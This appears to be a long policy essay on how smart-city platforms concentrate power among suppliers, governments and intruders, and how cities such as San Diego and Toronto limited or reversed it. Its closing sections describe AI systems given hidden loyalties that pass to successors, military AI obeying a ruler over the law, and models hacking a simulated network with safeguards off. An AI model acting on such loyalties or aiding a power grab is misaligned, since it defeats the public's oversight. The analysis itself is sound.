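Flock's chief executive said in June 2025 that sharing was "a local decision". That was formally true, but the company that owns the software decides which options its customers have, which one is the default and how clearly the screen explains them. After the controversy, Flock said it would put federal users in a separate category and exclude them from statewide and nationwide searches. Privacy groups doubted that this would be enough, but it was still a change to who could search the cameras of thousands of communities, and the company made it without a vote in any of them.

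A supplier that holds the data has power even when the city owns the cameras, because the city depends on it for what they record. The Los Angeles police announced in July 2026 that they would not renew their contract with Flock, objecting to terms that gave the company ownership of the data. The two sides were still negotiating in September, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026). A town with six cameras probably lacks the bargaining power of a police force that size and accepts the terms it is offered.

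Alibaba had less of this power in Hangzhou. It helped build City Brain, but the city's departments supplied most of the data and the police led the traffic team. Alibaba also had to stay on good terms with the state. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant, its financial affiliate, and the following April they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. Neither dispute was about City Brain, but a company in that position would take a huge risk by using a city's traffic system against the government. Hangzhou may depend on Alibaba for maintenance and new features, which could make the company expensive to replace without giving it any say over policy.

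A supplier with remote access could change or stop a system after selling it. The best-known suspicions concern Huawei, which sells "safe city" packages of cameras, networks and command centres to governments abroad. In 2019 the BBC reported that staff at the safe-city authority in Lahore, Pakistan, had found wi-fi cards in the cabinets of Huawei's camera system and told the company to remove them in 2017. Huawei said the cards were there to provide diagnostic information, and the authority acknowledged that the company had mentioned them in its bid. The cards could have given Huawei's engineers another way into the system, but the BBC did not report that anyone had misused them.

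In a 2021 lawsuit, an American software contractor alleged that Huawei had required it to set up a system in China that gave Huawei access to sensitive data from Lahore. Huawei denied planting any back door. The allegation comes from a company that was also in a commercial dispute with Huawei.

There is better evidence that Huawei's staff have served the governments that bought its products. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped security officials in Uganda break into the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician, and helped officials in Zambia find opposition bloggers. Huawei rejected the report. The Journal found no sign that executives in China knew about the work or that Beijing had directed it. On this evidence, the buyers gained power over their opponents, which fits the export studies' finding that a product's effects depend on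 the government using it. These cases don't show control from Beijing, though it is possible because Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services.

Serving many cities multiplies each of these powers. A company that can change one city's settings may be able to do the same for a thousand cities in an afternoon. A government that can compel the company gets the same reach, as the United States did by compelling SWIFT.

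### Leaving the network

Flock's customers have been able to leave. The Institute for Justice (2026), an American law firm that campaigns against warrantless plate readers, counted 284 local governments that cancelled or did not renew plate-reader contracts between the start of 2025 and 22 October 2026. Nearly all the recent cases involved Flock. The count excludes places that only paused their cameras or changed supplier. Denver, for example, replaced Flock with Axon and set new rules on data sharing.

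The early cancellations owed much to concern about immigration enforcement. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) describes residents who feared that local cameras were helping a federal deportation campaign. By August, places that had voted heavily for Donald Trump, including Lago Vista, Texas, were also cancelling, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). In November, San Diego's council voted to remove the city's plate readers and smart streetlights, as Hindmon and Rusch (2026) report in *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*.

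Most of Flock's customers stayed. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported in 2025 that Flock had cameras in more than 5,000 communities, so no more than about 6 per cent of them cancelled. Dunwoody, Georgia, renewed its contract after negotiating extra safeguards, because officials thought the cameras helped solve crimes.

Each departure could lead to others, though. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, said the system was "less useful" now that other local governments had dropped it. If every member of a network can search every other member's cameras, the number of links between members is roughly proportional to the square of the membership. A network that loses 10 per cent of its members therefore loses about 19 per cent of its links, since $0.9^2 = 0.81$. These cities mostly left one at a time, although Farrell and Newman's account of hubs suggests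 that users struggle to leave unless many go together. They could do so because a police force can work without plate readers, but a city that runs its water through a supplier's platform would find it much harder to leave.

Cancelling a contract does not always get the supplier's cameras removed. After Evanston, Illinois, cancelled its contract with Flock in 2025, the company reinstalled cameras and the city covered them up. *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (Feder, 2026) reports that the police chief in Plymouth unplugged cameras that Flock had not removed a month after the cancellation. A city can disable a camera by covering or unplugging it, but this does not affect records already on the supplier's servers.

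State governments also took some decisions away from cities. In August 2026 Texas stopped state agencies from funding Flock cameras, and Florida barred plate readers from state highways. Plano disabled its cameras after the Texas order, and Panama City ended its contract after the Florida one. Most privacy campaigners presumably welcomed both orders, but a governor could also use control over money and roadside space to push a city into a camera programme.

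### Intruders

An intruder needs nobody's consent but usually has to stay hidden. This makes watching through the platform much easier than operating equipment, because engineers investigate when a pump stops for no apparent reason.

Tehran's traffic cameras are the clearest case of intrusion. After an Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Israel had hacked nearly all of the city's traffic cameras years earlier. The report, carried in The News' *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026), relied on two unnamed people and said the images were sent to servers in Tel Aviv and southern Israel. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a senior Israeli defence official also said hacked traffic cameras had helped to locate Khamenei. Israeli officials have an interest in making their intelligence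 services look formidable, so "nearly all" could be an exaggeration.

The same cameras had helped the Iranian state identify protesters, according to The Week's *Israel spent years hacking Iran's traffic cameras to monitor Khamenei's movement* (2026). A government that links its cameras to watch its opponents therefore also creates a target for hackers, and may expose its own leaders to surveillance.

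The intruders seem to have avoided visible interference until around the time of the strike. They then disrupted parts of several phone towers near Khamenei's compound so that calls appeared to reach a busy line, according to The JC's *Israel spent years hacking nearly every traffic camera in Tehran*. Lawfare reports that cyber operations also caused a blackout during the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

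Intruders have also interfered with city services. In January 2024, malware cut the heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, for almost two days in freezing weather, according to the security firm Dragos. In April 2025, somebody took control of a small dam in Bremanger, Norway, and released 500 litres of water a second for about four hours before staff stopped it. Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers. Nobody was hurt, but places like Zaozhuang, where staff can already open flood gates remotely, could face a similar attack.

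Criminals usually want money. In July 2025, St Paul, Minnesota, shut down much of its network to contain a ransomware attack, and the governor sent in the National Guard's cyber specialists. That November, attackers disrupted emergency alerts across the country without having to break into each town's systems. They attacked CodeRED, an alert service that many American towns and counties rented from the same company.

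AI may make such attacks easier. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. However, the models' safeguards were switched off, no defenders were watching, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the models a head start. Many city networks are probably less secure than the simulated one, but the equipment that runs pumps and valves differs from a company's office network, so the result doesn't transfer directly.

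### A fire in Daejeon

An attack on a shared service can do enormous damage without giving the attacker control over what the service does. A single point of failure, where one breakdown stops many services, is easy to confuse with a single point of control. South Korea had an unusually clear example of a single point of failure in September 2025.

A battery caught fire while workers were replacing batteries at a government data centre in the city of Daejeon. The Korea Times (2025) reports that the fire knocked out 647 government systems, 436 serving the public and 211 internal. Automated reporting of infectious diseases stopped nationwide. The fire destroyed 96 of the systems and officials shut down the other 551, according to MLex's *South Korea scrambles to restore core government systems after data-center fire* (2025). Only 28 of the 647 had a backup server ready to take over, and The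 Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that none of the 96 destroyed systems did.

Housing the ministries' systems in one building didn't give the data centre's managers authority over those ministries. They could stop the disease-reporting system, but that didn't entitle them to decide who should quarantine. Authority can also be concentrated when the hardware is spread out. A mayor whose console had identical copies in three data centres could direct every connected service from it, even after a fire in one of the centres.

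The remedies therefore differ. Backup servers would have spared South Korea most of the disruption, but they don't limit whoever holds the administrator's password, and each extra copy is another place for an intruder to attack. Requiring several people to approve a command limits the administrator but won't keep the servers running in a fire. However, a point of failure becomes a source of power when somebody can threaten to trigger it. Ransomware works this way, and a supplier could do the same by threatening to suspend a city's service during a contract dispute.

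### Which shifts have happened

The strongest evidence is for changes in who can see a city's data. Federal agents and distant police forces searched American cities' cameras without the cities' informed consent, Chinese cities lost some of their ability to misreport pollution, and a foreign intelligence service apparently watched Tehran for years. The American case also shows that such a change can be partly reversed, at least when the city can do without the service.

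There is much less evidence of outsiders operating city equipment. Intruders have done it in Lviv and Bremanger, but only for hours or days, and neither case involved an integrated city platform. They could do harm but could not govern. A supplier could do more because it has legitimate access and can keep it for years, but Flock, Alibaba and Huawei do not appear to have used a platform to make a city government obey them. It is also unproven that Beijing could operate a Chinese city's platform over the mayor's objection, though it may not need to, because it can replace the mayor.

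The four candidates also overlap. Israel was both a national government and an intruder, and federal agents in the United States gained much of their reach through a supplier. A city that trusts its supplier therefore still has to consider which governments can give that supplier orders.

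## Whether a city can limit or reverse the concentration

The critics' fourth premise was that a city would struggle to undo a platform. San Diego is a useful test because it has shut down a streetlight camera network twice, in 2020 and in November 2026. The first shutdown lasted about three years, and the police then got a more capable network.

### San Diego's streetlights

In 2016 San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors. The Sustainability Department proposed the project as a way to inform residents about traffic and parking, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article on the website of PANA, a group that campaigned against the cameras. The city also wanted to save energy and money (Wray, 2023).

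More than a year passed before the police realised that about 3,000 of the lights contained cameras. They began using the footage in 2018, notably to investigate a deadly shooting at a restaurant. Footage from the network later also helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had killed a fleeing man.

Function creep usually adds a new use to the old one, but here police use replaced the original purpose. Planetizen (2020) reported that only about a dozen of the lights were producing information, and that the supplier, GE Current, owned all the analysed data while the city owned only the raw data. By that summer, according to Voice of San Diego, the traffic data had stopped and the system had become exclusively a police tool.

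The contract lapsed in June 2020, a month after Ubicquia bought the technology. City staff asked Ubicquia to turn everything off. Its chief executive, Ian Aaron, turned off the traffic and environmental sensors but kept the cameras running for the police at no charge, Voice of San Diego reported. The police also used the network that summer to investigate Black Lives Matter protesters, according to In These Times' *How San Diego Built a Surveillance Apparatus Under the Guise of “Sustainability”*.

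The council blocked further funding, and in September Mayor Kevin Faulconer ordered a shutdown. He supported the technology and blamed council members, who he said wouldn't pay for it until they had passed rules, according to Smart Cities Dive. The police had reportedly been willing to cover the cost themselves, which Tech Policy Press puts at $7 million.

The cameras on the city's lampposts kept recording even after the mayor ordered them turned off. They shared a power source with the lamps, so the city couldn't cut their power without darkening the streets. Gizmodo Australia reported that the police had lost access to the feeds, but that Ubicquia still had the footage and wouldn't turn the cameras off without payment.

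In August 2022, San Diego's council unanimously passed the TRUST ordinance, which requires a public review and the council's approval before the police can use a surveillance technology. A year later, the council approved a new camera network under these rules. The City of San Diego's *Crime-Solving Cameras First to Receive Authorization Under Surveillance Ordinance* (2023) describes a five-year agreement with Ubicquia for 500 cameras, paired with Flock's plate readers. The new network had a sixth as many cameras as the old one, but the old cameras could not read plates or recognise faces, according to a 2020 city report.

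Opponents then lost several votes. In December 2025 the council voted 6 to 2 to renew use of the streetlights and 5 to 3 to renew use of the plate readers (KPBS, 2025). The next day two council leaders asked the police to look at other plate-reader suppliers (LaCava and Lee, 2025, *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia*). The police instead quietly signed another deal with Flock, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In June 2026 four council members tried to cut the contract from the budget but fell one vote short, Voice of San Diego reported.

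The majority grew in November, after news that police investigators had used the plate readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim. The police said their policy allowed this. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports that two more members withdrew their support, making the majority veto-proof, and that Mayor Todd Gloria said he wouldn't use his veto. On 16 November the council voted 7 to 0 against the plate readers and 5 to 2 against the streetlights. Balc reports in *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras* (2026) that the council included the streetlights because the nearly $12 million contract didn't let the city drop one without the other.

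This shutdown went much faster than the first. By noon the next day only two police administrators still had access, and by Friday Flock had disconnected its service. Ubicquia is to remove the cameras at no cost to the city.

### Toronto's Quayside

In October 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a development agency that answers to the city, the province and the federal government, chose Sidewalk Labs to plan a 12-acre site called Quayside. Sidewalk Labs, which belonged to Google's parent company, Alphabet, proposed a district full of sensors, with traffic signals that adapt to pedestrians, robots that deliver parcels underground, and software that manages energy use.

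Opposition grew over two years. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario who was advising Sidewalk Labs, resigned in October 2018 because the company wouldn't guarantee that every firm collecting data there would immediately remove people's identities from it. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association sued in April 2019. That June, Sidewalk Labs published a plan of more than 1,500 pages that proposed extending its methods to 190 acres and creating an "urban data trust" to approve uses of data. By the end of October, the agency had made the company go back to 12 acres, drop the trust, and accept that existing privacy law and public bodies would govern the data.

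Sidewalk Labs withdrew on 7 May 2020, weeks before the agency's board was due to vote on the project. Its chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, said economic uncertainty and the Toronto property market had made the site too difficult to finance without giving up core parts of the plan.

Public opposition shrank the project, and the company said it ended the project for financial reasons. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because a smaller site left fewer buildings to share the cost of expensive infrastructure. The company also had an obvious reason to blame the market rather than its critics. But it withdrew two months into the pandemic, which makes the economic explanation believable, and the board might well have approved the reduced plan.

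Toronto is also a case of prevention. Nobody lived in the district or relied on its software, so the agency never had to keep a service running while it removed the supplier.

### Leaving once services depend on the platform

Opponents in San Diego had a coalition left over from the first fight, a well-timed scandal, and a yearly review that brought the question back to elected politicians. The cameras were also easy to give up, because the streetlights work without them and the police can investigate crimes as they did before. Santa Cruz was in a similar position when it voted 6 to 1 to end its own Flock contract, as KQED's *As Federal Surveillance Grows, Santa Cruz Axes Powerful License Plate Readers* reports.

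Lock-in would make this much harder. A council that weighs only costs will leave a platform if

$$hT > S$$

where $h$ is the yearly harm it sees in staying, $T$ is the number of years it would otherwise stay, and $S$ is the one-off cost of leaving. Suppose a council puts the harm from a camera network at $2 million a year over ten years, or $20 million in total. If removing the cameras costs $3 million, it leaves. Now suppose the same platform also runs the traffic lights, the storm drains and the water meters, and that replacing each of these costs $10 million. Leaving now costs $33 million, so the council stays, although the harm is exactly the same.

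A contract that lets the city drop one service at a time would bring the cost back down to $3 million. In San Diego, bundling helped the opponents, because a vote against the plate readers meant losing the streetlights too. If the bundle had included the water supply, bundling would almost certainly have saved the plate readers. San Diego also paid for its hardware and software by subscription, so it had no large investment of its own to write off.

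The city's own ordinance shows how dependence on technology makes limits on it harder to enforce. The ordinance gave departments a year to get their existing tools through review. As that deadline approached, none of about 300 technologies had completed the process, according to StateScoop, and the council extended the deadline by three years. Without the extension, the city would probably have had to pause tools that staff used every day, as Cities Today reported. Since the council relaxed the law for ordinary office and police tools, it would have been very unlikely to enforce a deadline that meant shutting off the water supply.

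Some Chinese cities also kept their health codes after the pandemic, which suggests that a system can be hard to remove once it is in place. A city that wants to be able to leave a platform should therefore work out how before it joins. At a minimum, it needs to own its data, keep it in a format that another supplier can read, and practise running each service without the platform.

### How X-Road keeps agencies separate

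Estonia has used a federated design for its national records since 2001. The system, X-Road, lets public bodies and companies exchange data without storing it all in one place. A city's road department could use a similar system to check which water pipes lie under a street before it digs.

1. The department's software sends a request to the department's own security server, a gateway that stands between its systems and the internet.
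2. The gateway finds the water company's gateway in a shared directory, signs the request, and sends it there directly in encrypted form.
3. The water company's gateway checks the signature, and then checks whether the company has given this department permission to use this particular service.
4. If it has, the company's database returns the answer, such as the position of three pipes, and nothing else.
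5. Both gateways keep a signed and time-stamped record of the exchange.

A state agency, the Information System Authority, runs the central server, which distributes the directory and the list of certificates that gateways should trust. Requests and answers don't pass through this server. The water company can withdraw its permission at any time, so it keeps the veto that agencies lose when a platform pools their records.

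The same design could carry commands. The water company could offer "close valve 12" as a service, give the fire brigade permission to use it, and refuse everyone else.

With X-Road, a city mainly loses the ability to find connections that nobody thought to look for. A central platform can search gas and sewer readings together for signs of a leak, whereas on X-Road somebody has to suspect the leak and ask, or the companies have to agree in advance to send each other alerts. Setting up permissions also takes more work. Six agencies that query each other need $6 \times 5 = 30$ sets of permissions, compared with six connections to a hub. X-Road also can't choose between an ambulance route and a flood diversion, so the city would still need an incident commander. The loss of speed is much smaller, because a request that already has permission takes seconds.

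Some risks remain. Whoever runs the directory could cut off a member, though this power is less useful than control over a pool of everyone's data. An agency can grant too much access, and the signed records would then show the resulting requests as valid. Individual databases are also still worth attacking. In 2021 a hacker exploited a flaw in a service run by the Information System Authority and downloaded the identity photographs of about 286,000 Estonians.

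X-Road wouldn't stop a determined government. Estonia's parliament could pass a law requiring every agency to open its records to one ministry, and ministers could pressure the agencies they oversee without a new law. But someone in each agency would have to change its permissions, and each exchange would leave logs at both ends. Officials would have a chance to refuse or tell a journalist, and courts could examine the logs later.

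### Keys, handwheels and limits

A city can similarly protect its equipment by using separate credentials, so that a water operator's login works only on water equipment and a traffic operator's only on signals. The platform holds no master password. An intruder who steals one login can then control only that service, and a mayor who wants to command both services needs both agencies to cooperate. This protection disappears if one technical team can issue logins for everyone, so each agency has to control its own.

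Manual operation helps when the software fails or someone hijacks it. In December 2015 hackers switched off the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the controls of three distribution companies. Staff drove to the substations and restored the supply by hand within about six hours. A city whose staff can do this can also risk a dispute with its supplier. But a government can lose this safeguard without deciding to, if it stops replacing the people who know how to run the equipment by hand, and lower staffing is one of the benefits that platform vendors advertise.

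Limits on what one office can command are discussed less often in these debates but could be quite effective. Suppose repairing a burst main requires closing three valves and cutting off a whole district requires closing 60. If one operator can close at most five an hour without approval from a second agency, the repair can go ahead immediately, but cutting off the district takes 12 hours. That leaves time for residents to notice and for a judge to act. Some real emergencies require closing 60 valves at once, so the limit needs an exception, and someone outside the mayor's office has to control it.

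The effectiveness of these limits depends partly on where the city puts them. An administrator can change a setting in the central software in seconds, but needs the water company's engineers to change a limit in controllers the company owns. A government with authority over the company could still order them to change it, so a technical limit mostly delays the change and makes more people aware of it.

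### Local surveillance ordinances

Civil liberties groups have promoted local laws like the TRUST ordinance since 2016, and more than twenty American cities and counties have passed one. Typically, a department must publish what a technology does and how the department will use it, the council votes in public, and the department reports every year. Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026) notes that San Diego passed its law in response to the undisclosed use of the streetlight cameras.

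These laws restore a veto, because the police need the council's consent for something they could previously do alone. But the police may not follow the council's conditions. In November 2025 the city's Privacy Advisory Board said that Flock and the police were not complying with the ordinance, and urged the council to stop using plate readers until the police had corrected their annual report (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025)). The board can only advise, and the council renewed the plate readers a month later.

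An ordinance binds a mayor and a police chief reasonably well, but the council that passed it can change it. Besides extending the deadline, San Diego's council later cut many of the ordinance's transparency provisions, according to the digital rights group EFF. Such a law is most useful when the council and the mayor disagree, and it does very little if both want the same surveillance.

A city could make the rules harder to remove by putting them in its charter, which in California only the voters can amend. But voters don't always favor privacy. In March 2024, San Francisco's voters passed a measure that lets the police test new surveillance technology for up to a year without an approved policy.

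Whether permission continues or expires by default also matters. In June 2026, opponents of San Diego's contract needed five votes to end it and had four. If permission had expired automatically each year, supporters would have needed five votes to renew it.

### The EU's rules for traffic and utilities

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Public authorities that already use such systems have until August 2030 to comply.

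Under the Act, a safety component is one that directly protects people or infrastructure, such as software that monitors water pressure. A program that only shortens queues at junctions may therefore fall outside the rules, even if it runs every traffic light in a city.

The EU's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep logs, and design each system so that a person can stop it safely. Public bodies that use these systems will have to assign trained people to oversee them. But the Act exempts infrastructure systems from three of the duties that would help residents most. A city doesn't have to assess how such a system affects fundamental rights before using it. The supplier registers the system with national authorities rather than in the EU's database. Residents have no right under the Act to an explanation of a decision the system contributed to. Lawmakers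 had reason to keep details of water and power systems away from attackers, but an explanation to one household would seldom help an attacker much.

Of the safeguards here, the Act is the hardest for a government to remove. No mayor or national government can repeal or amend it alone, because that takes a majority of the member states and the European Parliament. But governments have more influence over how it works in practice, because national authorities enforce it and each country decides to what extent it fines its own public bodies. The person who can stop the system also works for whoever runs it. A mayor who improperly orders a water shutdown still satisfies the rule that a human must be in charge.

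### A right to override

Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, observes that none of these laws fully specifies who outside the organisation running a system may interrupt it. He proposes three levels of authority:

| Who can intervene | On what grounds | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Duty engineer | Immediate danger | 4 hours |
| Designated municipal controller | The system crosses a limit on fairness, accessibility or service quality | 72 hours |
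| Civic board with community members | The harm is serious, persistent or systemic | 30 days |

Any resident could ask for an override, but only these people could order one. They couldn't choose what happened next, because the system would switch to a fallback the city had already tested, such as fixed traffic-light timings with a walk signal in every cycle. Otherwise, the power to stop a city's systems would itself be a source of leverage.

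One of the limits compares how much two groups lose. In a power shortage the ratio is

$$D = \frac{\text{energy lost by the group} \,/\, \text{its demand}}{\text{energy lost by everyone else} \,/\, \text{their demand}}$$

and the suggested limit is 1.2. Mushkani consulted city staff and groups representing older people, disabled people and tenants, partly through rehearsed emergencies. He then ran three simulations on invented data.

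In the first, a power grid had to cut 76.5 megawatt-hours in a day. The ordinary controller cut customers with medical or accessibility needs 5.61 times as heavily as the rest, relative to demand. With the override, the ratio fell to 0.69. The total cut stayed the same, so the other customers lost more than twice as much energy as before. In the second, a community centre lowered its heating at 8 pm while older people stayed until 10. Overriding this removed two uncomfortable hours and used 77 kilowatt-hours more, about 1 per cent of the building's consumption. In the third, on a street grid of 16 junctions, the median wait for pedestrians fell from 90 seconds to 56, while the average delay for vehicles rose by 6 seconds.

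The fallback can keep the ratio within the limit at each moment and still exceed it over a longer period, although Mushkani offers a proof to the contrary. Suppose that in one hour both groups want 10 megawatt-hours, and the fallback cuts the protected group by 60 per cent and the others by 50 per cent, a ratio of exactly 1.2, which is the limit. In the next hour nobody loses power, but the protected group wants 10 megawatt-hours and the others want 90. Over both hours, the protected group has lost 6 of 20, or 30 per cent, and the others 5 of 100, or 5 per cent, so the ratio is 6. The guarantee holds if both groups' demand rises and falls together. Otherwise, the city would have to track the running total.

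The simulations are reasonable evidence that a fallback can be made fairer without giving up much. They don't test political questions, such as whether a board would dare to stop a system the mayor likes, or whether anyone would obey the board. The limits are also designed more to prevent accidental harm by software than deliberate abuse by officials. If an official cut off one protester's building, a ratio that compares older people with everyone else might barely change.

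Mushkani suggests storing the limits and the time allowed for each override as code, so that reviewers can see every change. This would expose a government that loosened the limits but wouldn't stop it. The council could abolish the civic board just as easily if it had created the board by an ordinary vote, and a mayor who appointed its members could choose people who wouldn't object. The board would be a stronger check if community groups chose the members, the city charter protected their terms, and a court could order the operators to comply.

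## What cities show about gradual concentration of power through AI

A civic board or a city charter protects residents only while they have some way to make their government listen. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is that people could lose that influence as AI takes over the work governments need them to do. City platforms would matter to this hypothesis if they contributed to this loss, or if they showed it happening on a scale small enough to study.

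### Why governments need their people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their people partly because of deliberate arrangements such as elections, and partly because they depend on those people. A state taxes people's work, recruits them as officials and soldiers, and relies on most of them to obey most laws without force. A ruler who lets schools and hospitals decay ends up with less to tax and fewer capable soldiers. Treating people badly enough also risks an uprising that soldiers may refuse to stop. Even a totalitarian state needs people willing to work for its police.

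AI could end governments' dependence on their citizens' earnings without anyone repealing a law. Suppose a government spends 100 million dollars on schools, which eventually raises the pupils' earnings by 400 million. At a tax rate of 30 per cent it gets back 120 million, so even a government that cared only about money would build the schools. If AI does most of the work and the same schools raise earnings by only 100 million, the government gets back 30 million, a loss of 70 million. Voters could still insist on schools, but the government would no longer have a financial reason to build them.

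Oil states give some idea of what might follow. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that oil provides roughly 30 per cent of Norway's revenue, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway is the only democracy among them. It may have stayed democratic because it had strong institutions before it found oil, or because it depends less on oil than the others do. Three rough figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. If it is the second, good institutions would be much less reassuring in a country that got nearly all its revenue from AI.

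Pensioners are a good reason for doubt. They do little paid work, yet politicians in democracies court them because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and want the same treatment. Nobody knows whether a government would be as generous if almost everyone had stopped working.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't secure basic needs or freedoms. Under relative disempowerment, crime and petty corruption might fall and public services might improve, so a city platform that works well is not evidence against the hypothesis.

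City platforms hardly affect the tax part of this argument, because a city with automated traffic lights still gets its money from the same sources. They do affect the parts about labour and obedience. A city may need fewer staff to carry out its decisions, and it can detect or prevent more disobedience.

### Power grabs, economic forces and epistemic interference

Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile, *Extreme power concentration*, is about a world in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future, a far more drastic outcome than a mayor overruling the water company. She describes three routes to such a world and worries most about them in combination.

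One route is a power grab, in which somebody uses AI to seize an existing institution. Coups normally need many people to cooperate, because some soldiers have to act, officials have to keep working and the rest of the army has to stay out of the way. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could replace these people. A head of state might have military AI trained to obey him instead of the law. Somebody at an AI company might give its systems a hidden loyalty, which the systems would pass on when they helped build their successors. A group with a large lead in hacking could take the systems over.

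Armies usually buy new technology slowly, which would leave time to notice the danger. Hadshar finds this only slightly reassuring, because a military with little practice in vetting AI might rush to deploy it when a rival does. A coup also wouldn't require automating the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by convincing everyone else that they had already won.

Coup plotters who controlled a capital city's platform could see where crowds were forming and close roads ahead of them, which would otherwise take many police officers. This is a guess, and none of the known abuses of city systems was part of a coup. The elected government could also use the cameras until it lost the control room.

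The economic route starts with automation, which moves income from workers to the owners of AI. Governments could come to depend on a few AI companies for revenue, or one company or country could outgrow the rest of the world. City platforms contribute very little to this route, because a contract to manage traffic lights brings in little money compared with replacing most of a country's workforce.

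Hadshar calls the remaining route epistemic interference, meaning that most people lose the ability to understand what is happening and to organise against it. The causes could be secrecy, biased AI advisers, deliberate persuasion or the speed of events. A city platform can have this effect on a small scale if officials or residents have no other source of information about the city. In Zhengzhou, for instance, depositors had no way to check the data bureau's claim that "technical issues" had turned their health codes red again. *Local governments are using AI without clear rules or policies*, from researchers at Queensland University of Technology, reports a survey in Australia, Spain and the United States. The survey found a significant gap between what local governments do with AI and what the public knows about it, which isn't itself interference but makes interference easier.

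The routes can feed one another. Money buys political influence, control of an institution brings more money, and confusion makes both harder to resist.

### Power for a few people or for AI systems

Hadshar is mostly concerned with people who use AI to gain power over other people. Kulveit and colleagues also consider a future in which nobody is in charge, because people have handed so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer oversee them.

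*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, control is always relative to a particular person or group and a particular level of decision, and people can lose it without any AI gaining it.

Suppose a mayor asks a platform to shorten queues at junctions, and it does. The mayor controls congestion without knowing which lights have changed. A resident with a bad hip, who needs longer to cross the road, has lost some control, though the software has gained no goals of its own. Suppose the platform also drafts the mayor's transport plans, and leaves out a bus lane because its model gives bus lanes low scores. The mayor never hears of the bus lane and picks from the other options. The mayor has begun to lose control over which goals the city considers.

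*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares this to an old problem of empires, in which the ruler keeps the throne while real control passes to the secretariat that writes the reports and drafts the orders. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) go further and treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. Their claim is about what such systems do, and they take no position on whether AI is conscious.

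This is more misleading than helpful for today's city platforms, because people such as Hangzhou's police and Zhengzhou's officials still make the important decisions.

The distinction affects which safeguards would work. Requiring a second person's approval restrains a mayor who wants to abuse a platform. It does much less if the mayor and the second person both rely on the same AI forecast and neither can evaluate it. One kind of loss could also lead to the other, because a mayor who removes staff who might refuse orders may also remove the only people able to check the software.

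### Automated administration

Cities and national agencies have automated work that officials used to do, including speeding fines in the Netherlands, relief payments in Hangzhou and the assessment of legal cases in Beijing. The hypothesis also requires that governments become less responsive as a result.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically raised debts against welfare recipients, is some evidence that automated systems can insulate officials from the harm they cause. *The Chancellor Trap* argues that the scheme presumed its debts were correct and left recipients to disprove them, which kept ministers from seeing how much harm it was doing. The paper claims that a bureaucracy of human clerks would have collapsed under the complaints much earlier. That is plausible but hard to test, since human bureaucracies have also ignored a great deal of misery. The scheme used fairly crude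 calculations, so this kind of insulation doesn't need advanced AI. The insulation didn't last, because the scale of the injustice eventually led to a Royal Commission.

Automation could even make a state more dependent on its people's goodwill. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on legal scholars who warn that automated administration may weaken citizens' reasons for accepting an agency's authority, unless the agency repairs its procedures. If a city saves money by employing fewer clerks but loses residents' trust, it might have to spend the savings on enforcement.

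*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts nearly the opposite. AI decisions look more objective than officials' decisions, especially in matters too complicated for anyone to check, so people would trust the system most where they have least reason to. Robodebt partly fits both accounts, because officials treated its debts as correct at first and the public turned against it later. Trust probably lasts longer when victims can't easily recognise mistakes. A welfare recipient knows roughly what they earned, but a resident can't easily tell whether a flood model sent the pumps to the right district.

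Rules that make automated decisions easier to audit can also make them easier to abuse. According to *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026), stable criteria and repeatable checks allow later rulers to learn from the inside how to exploit a system. Suppose a city lets its platform close a street without further approval whenever a crowd-safety score exceeds 70. A careful mayor might never abuse the rule, but a successor could learn which inputs raise a peaceful march's score to 71, and every closure would comply with the published rules. Publishing the platform's permissions is otherwise a sensible safeguard, but the city would also have to watch for changes in how officials use them.

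### Cheaper prevention of protest

Kulveit and colleagues regard unrest as a last resort that forces governments to pay attention. They argue that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it has any effect.

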